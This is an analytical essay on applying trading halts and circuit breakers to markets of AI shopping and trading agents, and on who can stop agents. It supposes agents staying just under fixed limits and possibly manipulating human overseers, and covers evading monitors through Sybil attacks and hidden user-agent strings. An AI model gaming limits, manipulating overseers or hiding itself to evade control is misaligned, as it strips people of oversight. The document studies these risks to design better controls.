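Neither the length of a halt nor market turmoil explains much about why trade moves elsewhere in some cases and not in others. Investors lose almost nothing by waiting two minutes for a Xetra auction, whereas the NYSE's closure lasted most of a working day. But the European outages in 2020 also lasted for hours, and trade mostly waited for the main exchange to come back. The Xetra interruptions began with a price jump and the NYSE outage did not, but the 2020 outages were technical faults too.

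The better explanation is that traders took their prices from Xetra. Suppose a fast trading firm offers to buy and sell a German share on Chi-X at prices just below and just above the Xetra price. If somebody sells it 1,000 shares on Chi-X, the firm can resell them on Xetra a moment later and keep the difference. When Xetra stops, the firm no longer knows the right price and has nowhere to resell the shares, so it cancels its offers. The spread on Chi-X then widens, and ordinary investors wait as well because they would get a worse price.

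Several findings fit this account. The German study used the number of orders per completed trade as a rough sign of fast trading, and the shift towards Xetra was larger where that number was higher. Clapham and colleagues also cite ESMA figures from 2014 in which fast traders made 30% to 49% of trades in European markets but only 3% of those in auctions. In May 2023, a partial fault at a large European exchange shut out only the firms that quote continuous prices. Volumes fell and trading became more expensive, according to Markets Media's *Outage highlighted role of liquidity providers in European markets* (2024), but the analysis came from those firms' trade association, which has an interest in showing that markets need them.

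Between January and July 2015, Nasdaq offered the best available price for NYSE-listed shares more than 60% of the time, compared with just over 70% for the NYSE. The NYSE was alone at the best price for only 7% to 11% of the day. A trading firm that lost its connection to the NYSE could therefore still see a reliable price and had several other places to sell. This is probably why trade moved elsewhere in New York but not in Frankfurt, although nobody has tested this by giving one market the other's price system.

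European trading may depend on the main exchange partly because of software. In Global Trading's *Markets without makers*, Natan Tiefenbrun urges brokers to find and fix trading systems that take their data from a single venue. In October 2025, European trade associations were still pressing exchanges to follow common outage procedures, according to AFME's *Exchange Outages Highlight Need for Stronger Action on Market Outage Protocols* (2025). If the industry makes it easy to keep trading when the main exchange fails, it will presumably also be easier to keep trading when that exchange halts on purpose. A halt on the main exchange alone would then stop less trading elsewhere than it did in these studies.

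Trading volume and price swings do not always rise or fall together, either. Clapham and colleagues mention a 1988 study by Fabozzi and Ma of shares that the NYSE had halted but brokers could still trade directly. Volume fell there, as in Germany, but price swings grew. The overnight sessions of March 2020 also mixed the two patterns, because the index fund gained share from the futures while total trading shrank.

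In the German data, the shift towards Xetra was smaller on days when more shares hit their limits, and the rivals kept more of the trade. The study suggests that traders find news about the whole market easier to price than a sudden jump in one company. The result should worry anyone who relies on hidden halts in a crisis, because a common halt exists mainly for trouble that affects the whole market, and trading on the rivals seems to fall less then.

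### How much selling can leak before a lone halt backfires

In an invented example, investors want to sell 50 units of something that trades on two venues. The larger venue has a depth of 70, meaning it can absorb 70 units before its price falls by 1%, and the smaller has a depth of 30. Together they can absorb 100 units per 1%, so selling 50 units lowers the price by 0.5% on both.

Now the larger venue halts. Some investors wait, and the rest send their orders to the smaller venue. If 80% of the selling still arrives, 40 units meet a depth of 30 and the price there falls by 1.33%, compared with 0.5% without the halt. If only 10% arrives, 5 units meet the same depth and the price falls by 0.17%. The break-even point is 30%, where 15 units push the price down by 0.5%.

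The smaller venue's depth may also shrink, as it did in Germany. If it halves to 15, the break-even point halves as well.

| Share of the selling that still arrives | Fall if depth stays at 30 | Fall if depth drops to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.33% | 2.67% |
| 30% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| 15% | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 0.17% | 0.33% |

In general, a halt at only one venue reduces the price fall on the open venues only if their share of the selling is smaller than their share of the original depth. The size of the venue that halts also matters. If the smaller venue halts and every seller moves to the larger one, 50 units meet a depth of 70 and the price falls by 0.71%. If the larger venue halts and every seller moves to the smaller one, the price falls by 1.67%.

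The German figures allow a rough check. Before an interruption, the four venues together had about €720,000 of orders close to the current price. During it, the three rivals had about €50,000, or 7% of that, and handled about 4% of the trade that all four had handled before. Trade had fallen more than the orders available to absorb it, so prices on the rivals should have moved less than usual, and they did. But trading volume is only a stand-in for selling pressure, and the two percentages are close. If a tenth of the usual trade had gone to the rivals, the same calculation would have implied larger price swings than usual.

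When trading halted in New York in 2015, nearly all of it moved to other exchanges, which also supplied most of the missing orders. The shift was therefore less alarming than it looks in the table. Migration is dangerous when sellers move to another venue but buyers do not.

The sum covers only the period of the halt. Investors who wait may all sell when the larger venue reopens, so a small fall on the open venue does not prove that the halt solved anything.

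### Which case agent marketplaces resemble

All of this evidence comes from securities, and none of the studies looked at AI agents. What follows is inference from the mechanism.

Some of what agents buy has a reference market, and halting that market might be enough to stop trade elsewhere, at least while other sites depend on it. For example, many travel sites sell seats that they have to confirm with the airline. If the airline's booking system stopped selling, an agent could go from site to site and find nothing to book. A tokenized share that takes its price from a stock exchange is another likely case.

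Household energy is closer to the opposite extreme. An agent comparing tariffs needs only the quotes in front of it, and losing one seller does not make the others' prices less trustworthy. In the earlier example, the agents left retailer A and split evenly between B and C, which gave each 50% more homes than it had planned for. If B alone stops accepting customers at that point, the surge at C gets worse, because all 300,000 homes go there, three times as many as it planned for.

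Clapham and colleagues' finding that fragmentation strengthens the main market offers little reassurance about this market, because the German setting they studied had a main market. Xetra kept more than 60% of the trading in DAX shares throughout the period. Three equal retailers also score 3 on the fragmentation measure they used, and none of the shares they studied scored above 2.61 in any quarter.

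Even if agents can switch automatically, whether trade moves when a marketplace halts may depend on how many of its agents are buying for use and how many are trading for a margin. The fast traders in Frankfurt were also automated, but they left because they earned a margin between two venues, which disappeared when one venue halted. A shopping agent has a purchase to complete, so it may well try the next shop if one refuses. An agent that buys freight capacity on one site to resell on another is more like the Frankfurt firms, and would probably stop quoting if it lost its source of prices.

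Whether an agent moves to another market also depends on its instructions. A user may tell it to book a hotel tonight whatever happens, or to wait if prices look strange. Developers could make waiting the default when a large marketplace halts, which would deliberately create a hidden halt. But if copies of one agent do not wait, they might all pick the same next seller in the same minute, and one venue would receive the whole surge.

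Depth also means something different for ordinary goods. Sellers of a share can find new buyers at a slightly lower price within seconds, as they did on the other American exchanges in 2015. A hotel with 12 free rooms cannot offer a thirteenth when agents arrive from a halted booking site. As in the illustration, a lone halt backfires here because demand moves to other markets without the depth to meet it.

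Agents may also switch to a different good, such as flights when every seller of train tickets is halted. Evidence from stock markets is mixed on how much a halt in one share disturbs trading in others. Cui and Gozluklu (2016), in *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, examined 54 halts in large American companies' shares between 2010 and 2013. During the halts, trading volume and volatility rose in other shares that speculators tend to trade alongside the halted one. Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018), in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, compared London halts in the summer of 2011 with near misses, when a share came within 1% of its limit but kept trading. Other shares were less volatile during the real halts, by about half of one standard deviation of their usual volatility, and slightly cheaper to trade.

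The London paper suggests that the results differ because the American halts followed unusual trading in a single company, while the London halts followed more general price swings. It also warns that its result may not hold in a market-wide crisis, because investors who cannot sell one share may sell others to cover their losses. An agent that cannot book a train has a reason to look at flights even without a crisis, because its user still needs to travel.

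## What would trigger a halt, and who would see the signal

Anyone can watch the S&P 500 fall towards the 7% threshold for a trading halt. Trade between AI agents has no shared price or record of deals, so anyone who wants to halt it across several marketplaces needs other signs of trouble and a way to see them.

### Signals in place of a price

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose circuit breakers that respond to volatility and to signs that a group of agents is gaining power. They are concerned about more than market crashes because they think many limited agents with different skills could together reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, without any company building such a system on purpose.

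One signal is a rapid rise in the frequency of transactions between agents. Two repricing programs that keep reacting to each other would cause this, but so would the first hour of a holiday sale. Another signal is a single group of agents taking an unusually large share of a resource such as computing power. This might be a dangerous accumulation, or the group might just be working for a large customer with a deadline.

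They would also track how quickly new tools appear. Agents can write software that other agents then use, and a burst of new tools may mean the whole population is gaining abilities faster than anyone can check them. But the normal rate is also changing fast. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents, which found that the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Ordinary growth would probably have exceeded a limit on agent-written tools that looked generous in early 2025.

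Reid and colleagues also suggest watching for many agents switching marketplaces together, a signal that fits the tariff example better. Suppose 1,000 agents leave a marketplace in an hour. If they spread evenly over three rivals, this is probably ordinary churn, but if 950 go to the same rival, they are probably reacting to the same thing. Reid and colleagues would also watch for sellers that claim to be independent but move their prices in step, which may indicate collusion.

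None of these signals has a numerical threshold. Tomašev and colleagues give none, and Reid and colleagues call choosing one "non-trivial" even for limits on a single agent. The stock exchanges could test their thresholds against decades of index values, but agent marketplaces have no comparable history.

Signals based on the number of agents are also easy to fake. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many separate agents. A seller could send 50,000 invented shoppers to a rival's site, and a monitor might mistake them for a real rush of agents and halt the rival's trading. Tomašev and colleagues would guard against this by requiring every agent to register an unforgeable identifier linked to a verified legal owner.

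### From a small fee to a full pause

Tomašev and colleagues want the response to grow with the problem. At the mildest level, software automatically raises transaction costs for particular fast-moving agents or for one part of the market, or limits how many requests they can send. The strongest response is a system-wide pause on "all non-essential agentic activity".

Small fees can work because they fall mostly on agents that trade fast. In a hypothetical freight market, two reselling agents normally trade 50 times a minute and suddenly reach 2,000. A fee of one penny per deal would cost them £30 an hour at the normal rate and £1,200 an hour at the new one, while a shopper's agent that books one delivery would pay a penny.

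The paper doesn't specify the steps in between, but some of its measures against runaway capability gains would fit there. An operator could quarantine a group of agents and cap its resources, or switch off risky classes of tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves. It could also slow all dealings between agents.

The top rung depends on a definition of "non-essential" that the paper does not supply. An agent that pays a hospital's supplier and one that refills a fridge may run on the same software and use the same payment network. Somebody would have to label essential activity in advance, and every operator would have a reason to claim the label. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a similar worry about kill switches. Some members of the consortium, a group of industry and academic experts convened by the Bank and the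 Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked whether shutting off a system could unintentionally disrupt critical functions.

The ladder also assumes a purpose-built market. In the version Tomašev and colleagues describe, agents reach the outside world only through monitored gateways, a central directory lists them all, and a tamper-proof ledger records what they do. The operator of such a market could calculate every signal and apply every rung, but on the open web the data are scattered.

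### Who holds the data

For each signal, some company probably holds part of what a monitor would need.

| Signal | Who probably holds data | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of deals between agents | Each marketplace, for its own site; a card network, for the payments it carries | Deals on other sites, or paid for in other ways |
| One group seizing a resource | The supplier, such as a cloud computing company | Whether several customers are acting as one group, and what they hold elsewhere |
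| New tools appearing | Each public directory of tools | Tools that agents pass to each other privately |
| Agents switching together | Each marketplace, for arrivals and departures | Where departing agents go |

The last row is the hardest to fix. If 30,000 agents leave marketplace X, its operator can't tell whether they went to Y, finished their shopping or gave up. The operator of Y sees 30,000 newcomers and may attribute them to its advertising. To recognise a stampede, somebody has to match the agents that left X with those that arrived at Y, so the two companies must share identifiers as well as totals. That is difficult because they are competitors and the identifiers describe their customers.

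The companies that run AI models may have the widest view, because a provider receives requests from every agent that uses its model, wherever the agent trades. But a provider can't see agents that use a rival's model or run on people's own machines. It would also have to inspect what its customers' agents are doing, which many business customers would resist.

Reid and colleagues call the lack of any overall view the "population-scale monitoring gap". The study suggests that organisations that have accepted common rules should pool data in a shared monitoring system and report incidents to each other. In open environments, no platform sits between the agents, so nobody is naturally placed to monitor them. Researchers are working on ways to combine reports from volunteers or estimate overall activity from partial data, but these methods are at an early stage.

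Finance has a milder version of the same gap. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members distinguished two kinds of contagion. Trouble from an AI provider's outage could spread within minutes, and everyone would notice. Correlated errors could spread slowly from firm to firm, and might show up only when somebody compares the firms. Members thought regulators would have to help make that comparison. A bank's regulator can ask for its records, but a hotel-booking site may have no supervisor that collects similar records.

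### What herding experiments suggest measuring

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has examined what happens when agents at different firms respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Experiments suggest that too much similarity between the agents' actions would be a poor trigger for a halt by itself.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They split each model's trades into a part that pushed the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they average out as more agents join. If they have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average remainder among N agents is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ², where σ² is the variance for one agent. The first term shrinks towards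 zero as N grows, but the second stays the same.

In the study's data, one model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so adding more models could remove only about half of the variance. More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated remainders, but whether a pair came from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence for the capability trend is weaker than the 21 pairs suggest, because they all come from the same seven models.

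Correlated agents weren't always harmful. In a simulated market with accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, versus 100% with neutral comments.

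Agents that all buy at once may be correcting a price or following a false report. To tell which, a monitor would have to know whether they share a source and whether that source is right. The researchers could check because they set the true value themselves, but a monitor of a real market, such as one for hotel rooms, would not know the true value. A more practical measure might be how many agents run on the same model or read the same feed. This count would not detect a crisis, but it could show where a single error would spread furthest.

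Central banks are looking for better measures. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a joint simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The simulation, *Project Logos* (2026), will compare language-model portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules, to find conditions that amplify or dampen correlated decisions. Its planned results include metrics of AI behaviour, but the project is still running and has not produced any yet. Portfolio managers are also quite different from shopping agents, so a measure that works for them would need a separate test in other markets.

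### Rules that act before people can

The consortium's February minutes record a concern that agents may shorten decision times so much that they strain the usual escalation process, kill switches and circuit breakers. For example, if agents recheck prices every minute and an analyst takes 20 minutes to notice a problem, phone a manager and get permission to stop trading, the agents will have reacted to one another 20 times by then. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the consortium's Bank of England co-chair, said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic.

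Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that software halt trading first and then pass the anomaly to analysts. Trading resumes fully after the analysts have classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The researchers also suggest giving some automated systems permission to interrupt agents, because people may be too slow and agents could overwhelm or manipulate a human overseer.

Agents can learn where a fixed limit is and stay just under it. If the limit is 1,000 deals a minute, an agent can make 990. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers hidden and change them over time, much as auditors do not announce which records they will check. Reid and colleagues also want trigger conditions to be opaque to participants. Secrecy may also prevent traders from rushing to sell before a threshold is reached, since they do not know where it is.

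Hidden triggers make a halt hard to challenge. The American exchanges publish their thresholds, so anyone could check the halts of March 2020 against the S&P 500. If a marketplace halts trading under a secret rule, its users can't tell a real emergency from a favour to one seller. An outside auditor who knows the exact thresholds could reduce this problem, if users trust the auditor.

Automation is easiest to justify for the mildest measures. A mistaken one-penny fee does little harm and software can remove it within seconds, whereas mistakenly pausing all trading might leave travellers without rooms and firms without supplies. But the crises that call for a full pause are also those in which waiting for a person to decide does the most harm.

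### How many watchers must agree

Another safeguard is to have several watchers and require some of them to agree before a halt. Suppose five organisations each monitor agent trade, perhaps two marketplaces, a card network, a regulator and a university. Each detects a real crisis 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1% of days. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent.

If any one of the five can order a halt, a crisis goes unnoticed only when all five miss it. Each misses 20% of crises, so the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, and together they detect about 99.97% of crises. Each also has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, so the market halts without cause on 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of days, which is about 18 days a year.

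If three watchers must agree, the chance that enough of them detect the crisis is 94.2%, the sum of the chances that exactly three (20.5%), four (41.0%) or five (32.8%) do. False halts fall to about 0.001% of days, or one every 280 years. Some blockchain projects similarly require several keyholders to approve a pause.

Requiring two watchers to agree looks like a better compromise on these numbers. It misses one crisis in 149, compared with one in 17 under the three-watcher rule, and causes a false halt about once every three years. But the choice also depends on whether watchers might be hacked or act in their own interest. Two such watchers could stop the whole market under the two-watcher rule. Under the three-watcher rule, it would take three to force a halt, but three could also block one.

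### When the watchers share a feed

These figures no longer hold if the watchers get their data from the same place. Suppose all five rely on one data service. On 0.5% of days, it falsely reports a stampede and all five raise the alarm. In 10% of real crises, it shows nothing and all five miss the crisis. Counting its own separate mistakes as well, each watcher still detects 80% of crises and raises a false alarm on 1% of days.

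| Watchers who must agree | Crises detected, separate mistakes | False halts, separate mistakes | Crises detected, shared feed | False halts, shared feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 4.9% of days | 90.0% | 3.0% of days |
| Two | 99.3% | 0.1% of days | 89.9% | 0.5% of days |
| Three | 94.2% | 0.001% of days | 89.0% | 0.5% of days |

With the shared feed, no voting rule can detect more than 90% of crises. The three-watcher rule now causes nearly two false halts a year, about 500 times as many as before. Testing each watcher alone would not reveal the problem, because their individual records have not changed.

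If the watchers are AI models, their mistakes may overlap even without a shared feed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided only as much information as 2.18 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent. The usual formula for the effective number of judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, five watchers with the same error correlation as those judges would count as about two.

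Changing the model does not reliably help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, compared with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. These experiments tested models on judging text and making forecasts, and nobody has run the equivalent for market monitoring.

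The test closest to a halt decision involved AI systems that settle prediction markets by looking up what happened. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models were each right about 82% of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it fell short. The models often failed on the same questions, typically because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

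Watchers of agent marketplaces need pooled data to see agents switching from one site to another, but relying on the same data gives them the same blind spots. One solution is to require a vote from somebody who uses different evidence. If marketplaces report a stampede, for example, a card network could check whether payments have also moved. The market-wide halt for American shares has a similar weakness because it depends on a single index. But the prices behind the index are public, so many outsiders can recalculate it within seconds if it looks wrong.

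## Which companies can already stop agents from trading

Several companies can each stop an agent from trading, even though none of them sees the whole market. Suppose a café has an agent that reorders coffee beans on an online marketplace. A software company runs the agent on computers it rents from a cloud host, and another company's language model makes the agent's decisions. The agent shows the marketplace a digital credential, which is a signed statement of whom it works for, and pays with a token that stands in for the café's card. Six parties can interrupt this purchase.

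| Who | What it can switch off | How fast | By what right | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation running the agent | The agent, or its access to one shop | Seconds to minutes, if it knows where its agents are | Control of its own software | Orders already placed |
| Model provider | The model's replies to a customer | At the agent's next step | Contract | Agents on other models |
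| Cloud host | The rented computers | Minutes, after any notice period | Contract | Copies on other machines |
| Marketplace | Access to its own site | Minutes for an agent it recognises | Contract and control of the site | Trade on every other site |
| Identity issuer | The agent's credential | When the credential expires or a site rechecks it | Its terms of issue | Trade on sites that do not check |
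| Payment rail | Payments by a card or an agent | At the next payment | Cardholder agreement and network rules | Searching, bargaining and other ways to pay |

### The organisation running the agent

An agent's operator is usually the party that can stop it with the least harm to others. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, explains how this would work for Comet, the AI company Perplexity's web browser, which includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. If those servers stopped replying, the Assistant would stop mid-task, but the user could still finish the purchase by hand in the same browser.

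An operator may also be able to withdraw its agents from a single shop. Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September 2026, runs on virtual machines in Meta's own cloud (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026). Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, but Meta declined (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The operator is in the best position to stop its agents, but nobody else can make it do so just by asking.

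OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every job that runs a model on the company's research infrastructure, including the agents it uses in training and testing. OpenAI reports that the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The 35 seconds begin only after somebody has decided to act. The two reselling agents in the earlier freight example reached 2,000 deals a minute, so they would make about 1,170 more deals in that time. If people first took 20 minutes to notice the problem and agree to act, the agents would already have made 40,000 deals. Cutting the 35 seconds to five would prevent only 1,000 of the roughly 41,000 total.

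Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself goes down. In research, this loses some computing time, but in commerce every fault in the switch would halt trading, and the café might run out of beans. A commercial operator may therefore prefer agents to keep trading when the switch fails. But then the switch could be unavailable in a wide outage, when the operator may need it most.

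Thirty-five seconds is probably close to the best an operator can do across a large system, because OpenAI has already connected every job to one control. An operator whose agent has started helpers on other companies' machines would first have to find them. Stopping the agent also does not undo its actions. If the café's agent has already ordered 500 kilos of beans instead of 50, somebody still has to cancel the order.

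### Model providers and cloud hosts

An agent relies on its model to choose each step, so the model provider can stop the agent by refusing its requests. The simplest way is to disable the customer's access key, the code that identifies the customer's account. The agent then cannot go past its current step unless its owner has set up a backup model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has cut off agents in this way over business disputes. In June 2025 it ended most direct access to Claude for Windsurf, which makes a coding agent. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. Press reports said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf continued with other companies' models, and its customers could still use Claude with their own API keys. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw and similar personal agents on flat-rate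 Claude plans. This affected a whole class of agents at once, but their owners could pay per use or switch models.

A provider would find it harder to stop only the agents that are trading. The café's software company might use one key for thousands of cafés, and use the same key to answer customer emails and write staff rotas. Disabling the key would stop all of these services. The provider would have to work out which requests lead to purchases, but a request to compare bean prices looks much the same whether a person or an agent will place the order.

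A cloud host can shut down the computers it rents to a software company, or close the company's entire account, which may also hold its website and billing records. In the best-known case, which did not involve agents, Amazon's cloud division withdrew its services from the social network Parler in January 2021 with about a day's notice, citing posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore them, and Parler came back with another host about five weeks later. An agent is a much smaller program than a social network, so an owner who has kept a copy might restart it elsewhere the same day.

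### How Amazon keeps agents out

Amazon has tried several ways to keep other companies' agents off its marketplace. The mildest is to list them in robots.txt, a file where a website names the programs it does not want. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon added two OpenAI programs to its list, one that looks up live information for ChatGPT users and one that supports OpenAI's search engine. According to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*, these entries have no legal force and the programs can ignore them.

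Amazon has more power over its sellers. Its *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* requires all AI agents that use its selling services to identify themselves as automated, follow a new Agent Policy and "cease access if Amazon requests". The last requirement comes close to the power to halt trading, though only on Amazon. The stock exchanges had to file their halt rules with the SEC and wait for its approval, while Amazon only had to post a notice and treat sellers' continued use of the service as consent.

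Some sellers replied that they did not know what the rule covered. One worried that "automated software" might include the program it uses to collect new orders and send tracking numbers back to Amazon. Another asked about a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon. If Amazon ordered all automated software to stop during a crisis, a broad reading of the rule could leave parcels unshipped.

Shoppers' agents come under a different contract, the Conditions of Use that customers accept. In September 2026, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a pop-up message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating those conditions. Constantin reports that the blocking began on a Sunday evening, within days of Muse's launch. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse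 could use securely stored login details without seeing them.

The block shows that a marketplace can act quickly against a well-known agent, even one that does not identify itself. But the block covers only Amazon's store, so a Muse user can send the agent to another shop or place the Amazon order by hand.

### What the Perplexity ruling decided

Amazon's attempt to stop Perplexity through the courts was much slower. Amazon sent Perplexity a letter on 31 October 2025 accusing it of concealing its agent's activity in the store (Amazon, 2025), and sued in November. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial, on 9 March 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping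 Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports, and cancelled it on 4 August. The appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), leaving Amazon with no court order in force more than ten months after its letter.

The main question was whether Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally "accessed" its computers without authorisation. The district judge thought Amazon would probably succeed, because Perplexity had permission from the customers to enter their accounts but not from Amazon.

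Smith, writing for three judges, concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent instructions back, but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The law is also mainly criminal, so courts resolve its ambiguities against liability. Shoppers might face prosecution under Amazon's reading for helping Perplexity access Amazon.

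The ruling covers only a preliminary order and the facts of one product. The judges left open whether a company that controlled its agent more closely could be liable, and wrote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

If marketplaces normally come to rely on contracts to halt agents, the penalties they can most easily impose, such as closing an account, will fall on shoppers, because shoppers are the ones who agreed to the conditions, as Amazon's customers have. Most shoppers have no idea how their agent identifies itself to a website. During a market-wide emergency, a marketplace would have to enforce its halt against many individual customers unless the agents' makers cooperated.

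The dispute also gives agents' makers a reason to hide what their agents are. Browsers normally send each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the kind of program visiting. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the agent.

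Agents that identify themselves are therefore the easiest to stop. If a marketplace halted all declared agents during a stampede, undeclared agents could keep buying with less competition. To be sure of stopping those too, the marketplace would also have to close to human shoppers. Marketplaces could encourage agents to identify themselves by offering benefits such as faster service or reliable price data.

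### Why an identity is slow to withdraw

A digital credential could fix the problem of agents that hide, if marketplaces refused to deal with any agent that lacked one. The issuer signs a statement about the agent, and any site can check the signature without contacting the issuer. This makes credentials quick to use, but they are slow to withdraw because the issuer does not know which sites have accepted the café agent's credential and cannot tell those sites that it is void. A marketplace that checked the signature at login may not check it again for hours.

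The issuer can publish a list of withdrawn credentials, but this helps only if sites keep downloading it. Sites could instead check each credential with the issuer on every visit, but that would slow every purchase and give the issuer a record of where every agent shops.

Browsers have had the same problem for years, with no fully reliable way to learn that a website's identity certificate has been revoked. Partly for this reason, browser makers and certificate issuers voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029. If an agent's credential also lasted 47 days, waiting for it to expire would be far too slow in a crisis.

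Agents' credentials would need to expire much sooner. If an issuer withdraws a credential at a random moment, it would keep working for half its lifetime on average, which is 12 hours for a credential that lasts a day and two and a half minutes for one that lasts five minutes. But a million agents that renew every five minutes would send the issuer about 3,300 requests a second, compared with 12 a second if they renewed daily. If the issuer's system then failed for more than five minutes, all of those agents would lose their credentials.

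Short credential lifetimes would also let the issuer halt a whole population of agents by refusing to renew their credentials, all of which would expire within five minutes. This would work only at sites that demand credentials and keep rechecking them. It would also be crude, cutting off a hospital's purchasing agent along with a ticket reseller. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for agents among the missing infrastructure that their proposed controls depend on.

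### The payment rail

Card payments avoid most of the difficulty of withdrawing a credential, because a merchant normally asks the customer's bank to approve each online purchase. If the bank has withdrawn the agent's permission, the next request fails wherever the agent is shopping, and nobody has to warn the merchants.

Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce both use tokens, so the bank can cancel the token that an agent uses and leave the customer's card working. The café's owner could stop the agent and still buy milk with the same card. Mastercard also requires agents to register before they can pay through its system. It could presumably stop one company's agent for all users at once by suspending that agent's registration, without affecting other agents. Neither step would reverse a payment that the bank has already approved.

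Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, provides proof of what a user has allowed an agent to do. The user signs a "mandate", for example to buy up to £200 of coffee beans before Friday, and the merchant and payment companies can check the signature afterwards. The mandate has an expiry time, but if the user changes their mind on Wednesday, a merchant may still hold a signed permission that looks valid. AP2 does not move the money itself, so the user's bank can still refuse a card payment.

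Breeden says regulators and industry still have to settle questions including how users can securely give agents permission for several transactions at once, and who pays when an agent makes a mistaken or fraudulent purchase. AI firms and payment systems are developing their own protocols, which she warns could lead to "walled gardens". A halt on one protocol would then not stop agents that use another.

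A payment company can block an agent's purchases and still allow the customer's own only when it knows that an agent is paying. Comet's Assistant shops through the customer's own Amazon account, where the customer can store a card. Such a purchase probably looks to the bank like any other order by that customer. The bank could stop it by blocking the card, but that would also block the customer's own purchases with that card, such as groceries.

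A payment halt also doesn't stop agents that only make recommendations, which is still how most people use them. Businesses can still pay invoices by bank transfer, and some agents pay in stablecoins, whose issuers may have their own powers to freeze funds.

### Whether a few large firms could act as a halt authority

These limits apply to each company acting alone. A few large model providers and card networks acting together might be able to stop most agent trade, because many agents depend on the same few firms. Amazon's attempts to keep out shopping agents and crawlers involved a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Perplexity. OpenAI's programs help to answer about 50 million shopping questions a day, according to research by its own economists that Modern Retail cites. If OpenAI paused those answers, it would interrupt recommendations that a card network never sees.

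Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three model providers supply 85% of buying agents and two card networks carry 70% of the agents' payments. If all five firms halted trading together, an order would get through only if the agent used another model and paid another way. If the choice of model had nothing to do with the choice of payment, 4.5% of orders (15% of 30%) would get through.

But the choice of model and the choice of payment method are probably related, since people who run a model on their own computer are more likely to pay in unusual ways. If 80% of the agents outside the three providers avoid the two card networks, 12% of orders can't be stopped by either the providers or the networks. Another 18% of orders avoid the card networks but come from agents on the three providers' models. If half of these agents have another model to switch to, the total rises to 21%, almost five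 times the first estimate.

The effect of that leak depends on which sellers it reaches. By the earlier rule for lone halts, if 21% of the buying reaches sellers who hold only 10% of the stock, their prices rise about twice as much as they would have without a halt.

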